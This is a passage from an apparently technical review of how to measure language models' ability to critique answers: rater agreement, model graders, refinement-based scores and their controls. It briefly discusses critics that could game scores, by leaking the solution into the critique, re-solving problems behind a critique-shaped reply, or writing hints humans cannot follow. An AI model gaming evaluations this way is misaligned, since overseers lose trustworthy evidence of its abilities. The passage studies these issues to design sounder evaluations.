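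| Does it miss any clear and severe problems? | Missing problems | All problems mentioned |
| Does it contain a nitpick? | No | Yes |
| Does it contain a fake problem? | No | Yes |
| How concise is it? | Very wordy | Very concise |
| How good is it compared with the others? | The worst | The best |

The separate questions are useful because a critique can be right about a serious bug and wrong about something else, and an overall rating would combine the two into one number. In a published example, a function is supposed to open files only inside a folder called "/safedir". The code checks whether the path starts with those characters, so a folder with a similar name would also pass. CriticGPT identified this security hole, but its critique also faulted the function for being unable to write to files, which the task didn't require.

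The contractors compared critiques side by side because people's ratings are more consistent within a comparison than across separate tasks. On code with naturally occurring errors that someone had already caught, they preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The human critics had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about fifty minutes on each critique. CriticGPT also caught many more of the inserted bugs than the human critics did, but it invented more problems and nitpicked more.

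The team found that critiques with more claims were more likely to include the recorded bug, and that models that invented more bugs also caught more real ones. This tradeoff is hard to avoid. Suppose each claim independently has a 25% chance of naming the recorded bug and a 20% chance of being invented. A critique with four claims then catches the bug 68% of the time but contains at least one invented claim 59% of the time.

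The team controlled this trade-off with a search over 28 candidate critiques. They kept the one with the highest sum of a predicted quality score and a bonus for each section of code it commented on. A larger bonus produced longer critiques that caught more real problems but also invented more. The team did not know which balance would be best for training. People who edited CriticGPT's critiques included fewer invented problems than the model alone did for the same coverage, whatever the bonus.

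A study of the gap should therefore fix the number of points a critique may make, or report results for critiques of several lengths. Otherwise a model can close the gap by listing every possible complaint, and a rater who checks only whether the list includes the recorded flaw won't notice.

McAleese and colleagues also compared their critics with trained detectors. In the 10% of cases where the largest detector was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time. The team concluded that training a detector had not drawn out all of the model's knowledge, and left the gap for future work. The search effect helped the critics here, because they could make several claims about each program and raters checked these against a description of the bug.

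Good ratings also don't guarantee that critiques help people decide. In another experiment, contractors had 20 minutes to choose which of two solutions to a hard programming problem was correct, without running the code. An early version of the critic did not help them significantly. The team had needed many samples to find correct solutions to these problems, and the critic could not spot the bugs in the incorrect solutions.

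### How far raters agree

The 2022 labellers' agreement of around 75% on comparisons of critiques was about the same as their agreement on comparisons of answers. Since two people flipping coins would agree half the time, this is only halfway between chance and perfect agreement. It can still be consistent with fairly accurate raters. If each rater independently picks the better critique with probability p, two raters agree with probability

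p² + (1 − p)².

An agreement rate of 0.75 gives p of about 0.85, and a majority of three such raters would be right 94% of the time. But if raters tend to make the same mistakes, agreement overstates their accuracy and adding more raters helps much less.

How much raters agree depends heavily on the question. McAleese and colleagues found that contractors agreed much more about whether a critique included a recorded bug than about nitpicks or comprehensiveness. On real code without a recorded bug, they often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall.

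Scientists judging peer reviews show a similar pattern. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), experts rated individual points from human and AI reviews of papers in Nature-family journals. They judged whether each point was correct, then whether a correct point was significant, and then whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. Two experts agreed on correctness for 85% of human points and 88% of AI points. They agreed on significance, which had three levels, only about 60% of the time.

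Severity is therefore likely to be the noisiest part of the rating form. In the example about Azerbaijan, the writer called the recorded flaw minor, while the labeller who found it called it major, which is two levels higher, or about four times as severe. A study that relies on severity should collect severity ratings from several people and should report the results for validity separately.

High agreement between raters can also mean very little if nearly all the critiques are good. Two raters who each called a random 90% of points correct would agree 82% of the time. The experts' 85% agreement on human points is not much better than that, and it scores only 0.12 on one chance-corrected measure, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The same judgements score 0.81 on another measure, Gwet's AC1, because it corrects for chance differently. Researchers need to include plenty of bad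 critiques to find out whether raters can recognise them.

*ReviewScore* (2025) reports only moderate agreement on whether points in peer reviews were misinformed, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.489 (0 is chance). Ratings of whole reviews can look more reliable. In *TADDLE* (2026), two annotators agreed on whether a review was high or low quality in 84% of 90 cases. These studies used different reviews and raters, so the difference may not come only from what the raters were asked to judge. But raters who agree on a review's overall quality may still have objected to different points.

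### What raters miss

Raters overlook some errors much more often than others. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 online workers one explanation of a model's moral judgement about a picture and a short text. Some explanations left out an important premise, contained a contradiction or included an invented detail, and the rest had no errors. The workers had to say whether the reasoning contained an error.

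| Explanation | Workers who reported an error | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | – |
| Omission | 39.4% | 0.7 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 1.5 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 1.4 |

The last column shows d′ from signal detection theory, calculated with the 15.5% as the false-alarm rate. By this measure, workers were about half as sensitive to omissions as to the other errors. The true difference could be larger or smaller, because a worker who said "yes" didn't have to name the error and may have objected to something else.

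The odds that workers would report an error were about 40% lower with confident phrases such as "without doubt" than with neutral wording. Workers who agreed with the model's verdict also tended to report fewer errors.

Park and colleagues tested explanations of moral judgements, so their figures may not carry over to critiques. But raters of critiques face the same difficulty with omissions. If a critique makes two true but trivial points and leaves out the main flaw, it contains no false statement for the rater to catch. Asking raters whether the critique "missed anything" will not reliably reveal the omission, but showing them the recorded flaw and asking whether the critique identifies it should.

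Some rater errors are slips. In one of the 2022 samples, a misleading summary said soldiers took a girl's mother, when they had taken her father. A labeller recorded this as a critical flaw and then rated the summary 7 out of 7. A rating form can prevent this by not allowing a perfect score for any answer marked as having a critical flaw.

### Models as graders

Many recent studies replace the human rater with a language model. This is much cheaper, but it adds another source of error to the critique's score, and the size of that error depends on what the grading model has to decide.

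Ghiasvand, Amirizaniani and colleagues (2026), in *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?*, compared models' critiques of 1,227 photographs with critiques by people in an online photography forum. They asked four model judges which critique in each pair was more useful. For models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the judges preferred the model's critique between 9% and 81% of the time, although they all saw the same pairs. The judges largely agreed with one another and with two human annotators on how similar two critiques were in substance. A study that scored critiques by one judge's preferences could therefore have reported a very different gap depending on which judge it used.

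Automatic measures of text similarity were no better as a substitute. On a measure of topic overlap, the models' critiques scored 0.59 to 0.65 against the human critiques, while the human critiques scored only 0.51 against one another, even though the models' critiques were not more humanlike than the human ones. Asking for shorter critiques raised the scores on the stricter measures, and withholding the photograph barely changed the results, so the measures mostly reflected length, style and the text of the post.

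**Reference critiques.** A grader can also compare a critique with a reference written in advance. *MM-CRITIC* (Zeng, Luo et al., 2025) had GPT-4o write reference critiques with the correct answer in view. Each reference counted as 8 out of 10, and GPT-4.1 scored other models' critiques relative to it. Gemma-3-4B judged 55% of answers correctly and Qwen2.5-VL-7B judged 78%, but Gemma's critiques scored higher, at 5.4 against 4.8. Gemma might have been better at explaining flaws than at detecting them, but the grader also tended to give longer critiques higher scores, so length could account for some or all of the difference.

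**Matching individual points.** A more exact method breaks the reference into separate points and checks which ones the critique makes. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to divide people's written reasons for preferring one response over another into three to seven points. The model under test gave its five most important reasons, and a grader matched them to the human points. Each reason could match only one point, so a broad remark couldn't earn credit for several, and generic remarks scored zero.

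In one example, the task was to write advertisements of no more than 100 characters for a product called Tips. Humans pointed out, among other things, that one response never named the product and went over the limit. The models o3 and o3-mini both chose the better response, but o3 matched three of the four human points and o3-mini matched none. One of o3-mini's reasons was that the better response labelled its advertisements "Under 100 Characters", but o3-mini had apparently not counted the characters. *R-Align* (2026) uses a similar grading prompt to extract the decisive points from a human expert's explanation and then look for them in the model's.

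Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, mark each reference point as matched, missing or incorrect. With m matched, u missing and e incorrect points, the critique's score is

2m/(2m + u + 2e).

The formula penalizes a misstated point twice as heavily as an omitted one. With two points matched, one missing and one incorrect, the score is 4/7, or 0.57. But the formula covers only points on the reference list, so the score doesn't change when a critique invents a flaw unrelated to the list or finds a real one that the human critic missed. Any study that uses this kind of score needs to count invented flaws separately and have a person check points that match nothing on the list.

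**Matching a planted flaw.** The grader's job is easiest when there is one known flaw and a description of why it is wrong. The grading prompt in *Tampered ML* (2026), a test of how well models judge research designs, has four possible verdicts:

- The critique names the planted flaw and the right reason.
- It names the right part of the design but gives a different reason.
- It names another plausible flaw.
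- It names no valid flaw.

Under the prompt, a critique must also do more than mention the same dataset or metric, and it fails if its proposed fix would recreate the flaw. The grader considers whether the critique presents the flaw as definite or only as possible. *FLAWS* (2025), which tests whether models can find errors inserted into scientific papers, has a looser rule. A model succeeds if any excerpt it returns corresponds to the inserted error, so the test measures only whether it can locate the error, and returning more excerpts improves its chances.

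### Checking a model grader against people

Graders make mistakes even when the flaw is known, and these mistakes may all go in the same direction. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded whether models' reviews of a claim identified its specific flaw. One author independently labelled 100 of the reviews and agreed with the grader on 95. The author credited the other five with identifying the flaw and the grader did not, so the grader's total was 39 and the author's was 44.

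*LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) reports the same tendency on a smaller scale. The grader agreed with two security researchers on 48 of 50 findings and rejected real matches in the other two. The team also checked every match the grader accepted in the full study and found only one error.

A strict grader makes the discrimination–critique gap look larger than it is, because it lowers the critique score and leaves the detection score alone. A small sample of human labels is enough to estimate a correction. If the grader wrongly rejects a share r of correct critiques and wrongly accepts a share a of incorrect ones, then

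true rate = (measured rate − a)/(1 − r − a).

When the grader rejects 5 of 44 correct critiques and accepts no incorrect ones, the correction raises a measured rate of 60% to about 68% and reduces a measured gap of ten points to about two. The sample must include critiques that the grader rejected, since checking only the accepted ones cannot reveal wrongful rejections. The researcher should also estimate r and a separately for each model under test, because a grader may be stricter about one model's style than another's.

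Severity scores need the same check. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares model graders with human labels on a set of essays. For most graders, at least 98% of errors were scores below the human label. This offset may not change how models rank, but it changes the size of any gap computed from the scores.

Agreement among model graders can't replace human labels. Wang and colleagues found that two models gave nearly identical scores when matching reasons, so the result doesn't depend much on which of the two is used, but people might have matched the reasons differently. Tan, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching*, used three model judges to check whether mathematics problems were acceptable, then reviewed the 1,616 cases where the judges disagreed and overturned the majority verdict in 26% of them. For comments on students' essays,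 the judges often split over legitimate praise and one-word corrections, so very short critiques deserve extra human checks.

A grader's explanation of its own verdict is even weaker evidence. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad et al., 2026) compared twelve model judges with human annotators in seven languages and found that judges could give reasons that fully supported their verdicts even when people disagreed with them. Ten of the twelve judges also favoured longer responses more often than people did, and in nine of twelve pairings a judge preferred responses from its own model family. The grader should therefore come from a different family than the critic, and the human sample should include both long and short critiques.

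## Measuring articulation by whether the answer improves

A human's rating of a critique depends on what the rater finds convincing. Another way to score a critique is to give it to a model that rewrites the answer (the refiner) and see whether the answer improves. If the task has checkable answers, a program can score the rewritten answer, so nobody has to judge the critique itself.

### The refinement procedure

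1. Choose one refiner and keep its instructions and sampling settings the same throughout.
2. Have it rewrite each answer with the critique in view (critique-conditioned refinement) and again without any critique (direct refinement).
3. Score the original answer and both rewrites in the same way. A person or model who does the scoring shouldn't know which rewrite had the critique.
4. For each kind of rewrite, count how many answers went from wrong to right and how many went from right to wrong.

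The test needs sound answers as well as flawed ones, because a false critique can lead the refiner to spoil a sound answer. Suppose a study has 100 wrong answers and 100 right ones, with these results:

| | Direct refinement | With critiques | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers corrected | 30 | 50 | +20 |
| Right answers broken | 10 | 20 | +10 |
| Change in accuracy | +10 points | +15 points | +5 points |

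The critiques add five points of accuracy, a third of the raw 15-point improvement. They also double the number of right answers changed to wrong ones, which the net figure does not show.

The net figure depends on the mix of answers as well. If p is the share of answers that start out right, r the share of wrong answers corrected and b the share of right answers broken, accuracy changes by

(1 − p)r − pb.

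If the rates stayed the same but 90% of the answers were right at the start, direct refinement would lower accuracy by 6 points and refinement with critiques would lower it by 13. Adding critiques would now reduce accuracy by seven points, although neither the critic nor the refiner had changed. A study should therefore report r and b separately, because the increase in r measures how much the critiques help with real flaws, and the increase in b measures the harm from critiques of sound answers.

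### Why the baseline is a rewrite without a critique

Any rewrite gives the model another attempt at the task, and that alone can improve the answer a great deal. In *Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026), models wrote eight solutions to each mathematics problem, put each through four rounds of rewriting and took a majority vote. In each round the model continued or rewrote the solution, critiqued it and corrected it.

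The small model Qwen2.5-1.5B reached 58.0% on MATH500 this way, compared with 29.4% for a majority vote over eight solutions without rewriting. When the team left out the critiques and kept the other steps, accuracy was still 55.6%. Rewriting alone accounted for 26.2 of the 28.6 points gained, and the critiques added only 2.4. Even that small gain may not come from the content of the critiques, since writing them also takes extra computation.

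Comparing against direct refinement also corrects for refiners that lower accuracy. If a refiner lowers accuracy by six points without critiques and by two points with them, the raw change is negative, but the critiques still improved accuracy by four points relative to direct refinement.

### The 2022 refinement results

Saunders and colleagues used this comparison as a further check on their critiques of summaries. The same model wrote the summary, the critique and the rewrite. Refinement with critiques appeared to beat direct refinement, but only when the team sampled several critiques and gave the refiner the one with the highest helpfulness score. Sampling more critiques seemed to improve the rewrites further, although the results were noisy. Both kinds of refinement clearly improved summaries written by the larger models but did little or nothing for those written by the smaller ones.

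To give direct refinement a similar advantage, the team then had the model rewrite each summary eight times without a critique, and the detector picked the best rewrite. This possibly worked better than refinement with selected critiques. Writing eight new summaries from scratch and letting the detector choose was roughly as good as using critiques, for about the same computation.

The critiques may still have contained useful information despite these results. The rival methods used the detector to choose among finished rewrites or summaries, while the critique method used the helpfulness score to choose a critique. If a model detects flaws better than it explains them, that alone gives the rival methods an advantage.

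The team asked for a rewrite of every summary, but also used the detector to decide whether to keep the rewrite or the original. This makes sense when the goal is a better summary, because rewriting a perfect summary can only make it worse. It is a drawback for measuring articulation, because the detector can discard a rewrite that a bad critique has spoiled, which makes the right-to-wrong count too low. When the team forced the models to keep the rewrite, the small models were exceptionally bad at using critiques. The training may have contributed, since every example of refinement with a critique used one that a person had written, so the models had little practice at ignoring a bad critique.

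### RealCritic's correction score

For tasks with exact answers, *RealCritic* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) scores a critique by the correction that follows it. The model receives a problem and a solution, critiques the solution and then writes a corrected version in the same reply. Its score is the share of final answers that are right. The team chose this measure after a human audit found that scoring only the verdict passed many poor critiques.

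One example is a problem about how many lawns three people can mow together in two hours if two of them take 48 minutes per lawn and the third takes 24. The model's first solution rounded each person's total down to a whole number and got nine. The critique of this solution was that unfinished lawns also count when people work together, and the corrected solution added their speeds and got ten.

A model could get a high correction score by ignoring the solution and solving the problem again. Tang and colleagues use two safeguards against this:

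- The prompt tells the model to go through the solution step by step and stop at the first error. The model then has to copy the steps before the error, correct the wrong one and continue from there.
- An optional check uses another model to look for replies that solve the problem before critiquing the solution, or that identify an error and then work around it instead of fixing it.

The check is optional because experts reviewed 100 critiques and found that 98% followed the required format. But a model can follow the format and still re-solve the problem. The strongest model in the test, o1-mini, reasons privately before it replies, so it could find the answer first and then write a critique that leads to it.

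The scores also leave this possibility open. About half of the test's 2,093 problems come with a correct solution, so a model that copied every solution would score about 50%. Tang and colleagues report GPT-4o's 84.6% on GSM8K as a gain of 34.6 points over that baseline. But GPT-4o got 94.9% on the same problems when it solved them from scratch, so it would have scored higher by ignoring the solutions. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, GPT-4o scored 45.3%, below the 50% for copying but above the 36.3% it got from scratch.

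A separate test used only wrong solutions, so its score is the share of wrong answers corrected.

| Llama 3.1 70B | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved from scratch | 93.4% | 65.3% | 31.1% |
| Wrong solutions corrected | 85.3% | 47.0% | 18.7% |

The model corrected the most solutions on the dataset it could solve best. This could be because it was re-solving the problems, or because it had to understand a problem well to find the error. Testing rewrites without a critique would help separate these explanations, but *RealCritic* compares the score only with copying and with solving from scratch.

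The number of answers that change in each direction is more informative than the total score. On ARC, a set of school science questions, o1-mini's accuracy rose from 68.1% to 87.5% after it critiqued its own answers. The published percentages imply that, out of 263 answers, 68 went from wrong to right and 17 from right to wrong. The model corrected 81% of its wrong answers and broke 9% of its right ones. However, the other five models all scored above 86% on these questions at the first attempt, so o1-mini's first score was unusually low for a strong model. It may have made formatting or careless mistakes, which a second attempt without a critique could also fix.

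In *RealCritic*, the same model writes both the critique and the correction, so a low score may mean that it explained the flaw badly or that it failed to fix a flaw it had explained well. A study of the discrimination–critique gap can avoid this ambiguity by passing only the critique to a separate refiner and using the same refiner for every critic.

### Critique utility

Many tasks, such as dialogue, have no single right answer. Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, therefore define the utility of a critique as the probability that a judge prefers the rewrite to the original answer. If y₀ is the original and y₁, …, y_M are rewrites made with the critique c, the estimate is

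CU(c) = (s₁ + … + s_M)/M,

where s is 1 if the judge prefers the rewrite, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the judge prefers the original. For training critics, the team drew five rewrites per critique and had a model judge each one twice, with the order of the two answers swapped, because model judges can favour whichever answer comes first.

Critique utility is a win rate against the original answer, so 50% means no net improvement. It has the same weakness as any raw improvement score, because a rewrite can beat the original without help from the critique. Yu and colleagues also tested direct refinement. The table compares direct refinement with critiques from LLaMA-2-7B-Chat before and after the team trained the model to write high-utility critiques. The last column is the trained critic's score minus the direct refinement score.

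| Task | Direct refinement | Untrained critic | Trained critic | Added by the trained critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | 75.2 | 83.5 | 90.4 | +15.2 |
| Summarisation | 77.6 | 63.4 | 77.4 | −0.2 |
| Question answering | 79.9 | 87.1 | 94.3 | +14.4 |
| Mathematics | 64.5 | 60.1 | 70.7 | +6.2 |
| Programming | 65.8 | 59.7 | 72.5 | +6.7 |
| Average | 72.6 | 70.8 | 81.1 | +8.5 |

Critique utility alone can overstate how much a critic helps. On every task, the judge (GPT-4 in this test) preferred the rewrites made with the untrained critic far more often than the originals, but on average the rewrites did slightly better with no critique. Even the trained critic added nothing to summarisation, despite a utility of 77.4%. The figures also depend on the judge's preferences, and a slightly better rewrite counts as much as one that fixes a serious error.

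Researchers also use this kind of score as a reward. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models to critique computer code so that one fixed model could correct it as well as possible. The critics also helped stronger models, so they had learned more than how to help the model they trained with. But a critic rewarded only for the rewrite has an incentive to write the solution into the critique, whether or not it explains the flaw.

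### Controls for what the critique contributes

Direct refinement removes the effect of a second attempt. Other controls are needed to find out which part of a critique made the difference.

| What the refiner gets | What the control measures |
|---|---|
| Nothing but the answer | The effect of a second attempt |
| "This answer is wrong" | The effect of knowing that there is a flaw |
| A real critique of a different answer | The effect of text that reads like a critique |
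| The critique with the correct answer removed | The effect of the diagnosis without the solution |
| No critique, but more attempts | The effect of extra computation |

A generic message, "This answer is wrong", contains exactly the information in a detector's verdict. On flawed answers, the value of detection is the improvement from no message to the generic message, and the value of explanation is the further improvement from the generic message to the real critique. If a refiner corrects 30% of wrong answers with no message, 40% with the generic message and 50% with the critique, half of the critique's benefit comes from detection. The generic message should also be tested on sound answers, because it may lead the refiner to change something that was right.

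**A critique of a different answer** has the length, tone and detail of a real critique but isn't relevant to the answer being revised. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues used this control, along with direct refinement and a generic critique, in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026). In the generic critique, they asked for improvements in areas such as clarity and correctness without saying that the answer was wrong. The refiner, Qwen3-8B, rewrote its own answers to the WritingBench writing tasks. The original answers had an average score of 72.33.

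| Critique | Change in score |
|---|---|
| None | +0.97 |
| Generic | +1.01 |
| From the trained critic, for a different task | +0.55 |
| From the trained critic, for this answer | +2.78 |

Refinement with the right critique scored 1.81 points higher than direct refinement, so the critique's content mattered. A critique written for a different answer was worse than none, which suggests the refiner acted on advice that didn't apply.

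Subtracting the direct-refinement baseline also widens the gap between critics. Critiques from gpt-oss-120B, a much larger model without this training, improved the score by 1.49 points, and those from the trained critic improved it 1.9 times as much. After subtracting the baseline, the improvement is 1.81 points for the trained critic and 0.52 for gpt-oss-120B, a ratio of 3.5.

Kapusuzoglu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement*, ran similar controls on training data. They trained a model separately on three versions of a dataset of about 10,000 mathematics problems. Each problem came with the model's own first answer, a critique and a better answer from a stronger model, and only the critiques differed between versions. The trained models then attempted new problems, including the competition sets AMC23 and AIME24, without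 seeing any critique.

| Critiques in the training data | MATH500 | AMC23 | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific and relevant | 55.5% | 31.7% | 12.2% |
| Specific, but for a different problem | 53.3% | 18.3% | 6.7% |
| The same generic text every time | 54.0% | 26.7% | 7.8% |

The order is the same as in Kim and colleagues' experiment, with critiques of the wrong problem doing worse than a generic text. The evidence is weaker than it looks from the percentages, because AMC23 has only 40 problems and relevant critiques beat generic ones there by two problems. Another limitation is that the experiment measures which critiques help a model learn, while a study of articulation needs to measure which critiques help a refiner fix a given answer.

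A critique that says "the answer should be 27" can produce a perfect rewrite without explaining the flaw. Experimenters can control for this by removing the final answer, and any corrected value that leads straight to it, before the refiner sees the critique. A program can remove numbers and multiple-choice letters, but a person should check longer critiques.

For some tasks, the explanation and the correction are nearly the same. Removing the correct answer from a valid RACE critique such as "the answer to question 2 should be A" leaves "the answer to question 2 is wrong", which only locates the flaw. The critique of the Minecraft summary would lose the fact that the setting is a video game. A study should therefore report scores for both the full and the edited critique. The full one may get too much credit because it contains the answer, and the edited one may get too little because part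 of the explanation is missing.

**Equal computation.** Bilal and colleagues estimate the computation for each call to a model as

2P(T_in + T_out),

where P is the number of parameters and the T's are the numbers of tokens the model reads and writes. Suppose that a question has 200 tokens, an answer or rewrite 500 and a critique 200, and that all the models are the same size. A direct rewrite then processes 1,200 tokens. Writing a critique processes 900 and rewriting with it 1,400, for a total of 2,300. The fair rival to one critique is therefore about two direct rewrites.

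If the model writes eight critiques, scores each for helpfulness and rewrites the answer once, it processes about 15,800 tokens. If it instead writes eight direct rewrites and a detector scores each one, the total is about 15,200. Choosing the best of eight critiques therefore takes nearly the same amount of computation as choosing the best of eight direct rewrites. Methods with equal numbers of samples can still differ widely in computation. In Bilal and colleagues' main comparison, every method gets eight solutions, but their own method calls the model 13 times per solution, while a majority vote calls it once.

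### When a better critique is beyond the refiner

A refiner can fail to carry out a good critique. Kim and colleagues tested how much this matters on 1,000 writing tasks. They first varied the size of the critic while keeping the answer and the refiner fixed, then varied the size of the refiner while keeping the answer and the critique fixed. One model judge rated each critique without seeing the rewrite, and another rated how fully the rewrite carried out the critique. All scores are on a ten-point scale.

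With Qwen3-8B as the refiner, replacing an 8B critic with a 32B one raised the critiques' rating by 0.13, but the score for how fully the refiner carried them out fell by 0.22. Across five refiners, a larger critic improved the final answer by only 0.02 to 0.15 points, while a larger refiner given the same critiques improved it by 0.31 to 0.56.

In one case, the task was a martial-arts story in which calligraphy shapes the characters and the plot. The 8B critic produced a few separate suggestions, such as adding a former rival and giving the mentor a bigger part, and the refiner followed most of them. The 32B critic's suggestion was to make the symbolism, the rival's story, the climax and the ending work together. The refiner added some symbols and left the rest mostly unchanged. The judges rated the 32B critique higher than the 8B one (9.00 against 8.33), but rated the refiner lower on how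 fully it carried out the 32B critique (3.50 against 8.75).

Kim and colleagues picked this case because it illustrates the problem, and they caution against concluding that small critics are better in general. The larger critics still led to slightly better answers on average. But a refinement score can fail to reflect most of an improvement in the critiques, so researchers who used only this score might conclude that a model had not become better at explaining flaws when it had.

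The refiner can also affect how critics compare. Kim and colleagues trained three critics, each to help a different model, and used their critiques to make training data for Qwen3-8B. The critic trained to help Qwen3-8B led to a gain of 3.63 points, compared with 2.75 and 2.29 for the other two. A study that ranks critics should therefore use at least two refiners and check whether the ranking stays the same.

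### When larger critics barely change the result

Yang, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines*, tested the effect of model size more broadly. They used one model to write an answer, another to critique it and a third to rewrite it. They varied the size of one of the three between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters while keeping the other two at 32 billion. For the four tasks scored in percentages, the table gives the difference between the best and worst results in percentage points. The last column gives the average improvement from rewriting with the smallest critic's critique rather than with none.

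| Task | Range across critic sizes | Range across refiner sizes | Smallest critic compared with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning meetings | 9.0 | 32.0 | +9.7 to +10.3 |
| Summarising news | 8.0 | 23.4 | +4.6 to +5.2 |
| Logic puzzles | 3.9 | 13.4 | +7.9 to +8.0 |
| Speeding up programs | 4.0 | 50.0 | +9.0 to +11.1 |

Having a critic helped, but the critic's size mattered much less than the refiner's. The word "barely" is too strong for the first two tasks, where a range of eight or nine points is substantial, but it fits the other two better.

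One explanation is that the critiques were not very different. When the team rated critiques of the logic puzzles by hand, 64% from the smallest critic and 70% from the largest were free of misleading advice. The largest critic differed mostly in finding additional errors. In one meeting plan, Ronald's meeting was 15 minutes too short and Nancy's began before she was free. The smallest critic identified only the problem with Ronald's meeting, while the largest identified both.

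The refiner may also have made up for what the small critic missed. A 32B refiner given only the problem with Ronald's meeting may recheck the whole plan and find the problem with Nancy's. The refined answer would then not show whether the critique was partial or complete. The experiment did not include a generic message or critiques of other answers, so it is unclear how much of the last column comes from the content of the smallest critic's critiques and how much from the refiner being told that something was wrong.

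Weak refiners caused a different problem by making some answers worse. With the other models at 32B, 12 of the 30 combinations of task and refiner size gave worse results than leaving the answer alone. Yang and colleagues examined 50 cases where the smallest refiner had made an answer worse. In 41 of them, the critique was not misleading, but the refiner changed parts that were already right while trying to follow it. A count of right-to-wrong changes can therefore include the refiner's mistakes as well as the critic's, which is another reason to subtract the count for direct refinement.

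A critique that a person has written about a known flaw can show whether a refiner is suitable. If the refiner corrects a share r_h of wrong answers with these critiques, r_c with the model's critiques and r_d with none, then

(r_c − r_d)/(r_h − r_d)

is the fraction of the possible benefit that the model's critiques deliver. With rates of 70%, 50% and 30%, it is one half. If r_h is barely above r_d, the refiner either fixes nearly everything by itself or can't use even a good critique, and the study needs a different one.

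### When a critique helps answers it was not written for

A critique of one answer can also improve other answers to the same question. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, answer each question up to 16 times. The much smaller Phi-4-mini critiqued each answer, and Phi-4 rewrote it. The team then reused a single critique per question for all the answers. Where such critiques existed, the "best" critique was one that had turned a wrong answer right, and the "worst" was one that had turned a right answer wrong.

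The table gives the share of questions for which at least one of 16 final answers was right. GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, and IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions.

| Method | GPQA Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| First answers, no rewriting | 83.8% | 77.8% |
| Each answer with its own critique | 90.4% | 90.8% |
| The best critique for every answer | 92.4% | 90.9% |
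| A random critique for every answer | 87.4% | 88.5% |
| The worst critique for every answer | 83.3% | 88.0% |

One well-chosen critique did as well as 16. Jin and colleagues suggest that a good critique may describe a common error, a missing condition or a better approach, any of which could help with several answers. Alternatively, the best critiques may have revealed the correct answer. The team used the correct answers to choose them, and on a multiple-choice test a critique that names the right option helps every answer to the question. Removing mentions of the correct option from the critiques would test this.

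On IFEval, rewriting with even the worst critiques scored ten points higher than not rewriting. Much of the benefit probably comes from the second attempt, but the experiment can't confirm this because it didn't include rewrites without a critique. Scores also rise with variety, because only one of the 16 answers has to be right, and rewriting may produce a wider range of answers.

When both methods use Phi-4 equally often, rewriting is ahead on IFEval at every number of uses tested, but results on GPQA Diamond are mixed. Eight answers with eight rewrites score 86.4% on GPQA Diamond, against 83.8% for 16 answers without rewriting. With half as many uses, rewriting scores 77.3% against 81.3%.

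The results for a single answer also show roughly how noisy the scores are. With one answer there is only one critique, so the best, random and worst critiques should be the same. Yet their scores on IFEval range from 68.3% to 73.8%. If this spread comes only from random sampling of the rewrites, a gap of a few points between critics means little without several rewrites per answer.

A good score is harder to interpret when the same critique could improve many different answers. "Check the boundary case" may be good advice for any answer to a question without identifying what is wrong with this one. A study can measure how specific the critiques are by giving the refiner a critique of another answer to the same question. If that improves the answer just as much, the original critique helps with the question more than it explains the flaw.

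### What refinement and human ratings each miss

A refinement test catches critiques that are convincing but wrong. The reviewer that cited the nine-point circle to reject a correct answer of 17 might have persuaded many raters, but the test counts the change from 17 to 7 as a correct answer made wrong. The test also gives little credit to vague complaints such as "the answer could give more detail", because they can't help a refiner more than a generic message does. A rater who approves of such a complaint doesn't make that comparison.

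Human ratings are better for flaws that the refiner can't fix. If a proof depends on a step that nobody can repair, a critique that identifies the step gives a supervisor reason to reject the proof, but it may not improve the rewrite. A rater can also confirm that a critique identifies the planted flaw, while a better score after refinement may come from an unrelated change. Kim and colleagues address this by having a judge read the answer, the critique and the rewrite, and check whether the critique identifies a real weakness, whether the rewrite follows the critique and whether that aspect of the answer improves. If the flaw was planted, it is simpler to check whether that flaw is gone.

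The most important difference is that a model, rather than a person, reads the critique. A critique may help a model through a hint or technical shorthand that a human reader can't follow, and neither critique utility nor the reward in Xie and colleagues' training requires that anyone understand it. Such a critique doesn't count as articulation if a person can't check what it claims. Researchers should therefore show people a sample of the critiques that led to successful corrections, without the rewrites, and ask them to state the flaw in their own words. If they often can't, the refinement score overstates how well the model explains flaws, and so understates the discrimination–critique gap.

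## Holding detection constant

A low score in human ratings or refinement tests doesn't by itself show a gap, because the model may never have noticed the flaw. Researchers therefore need to compare, for each answer, what the model detected with what it explained.

### Detection and explanation in one table

For each flawed answer, the study collects a detection verdict and a forced critique from the same model. A rater or a program then checks whether the critique names the real flaw. With 1,000 flawed answers, the results might look like this:

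| | Valid critique | No valid critique | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected | 600 | 200 | 800 |
| Not detected | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| Total | 650 | 350 | 1,000 |

The model detected 80% of the flaws and wrote a valid critique for 65%, so the raw gap is 15 points. It explained 600 of the 800 flaws it detected, or 75%. The other 200 are the evidence of a problem with articulation. The 150 flaws it neither detected nor explained lower both scores equally, so they don't affect the gap.

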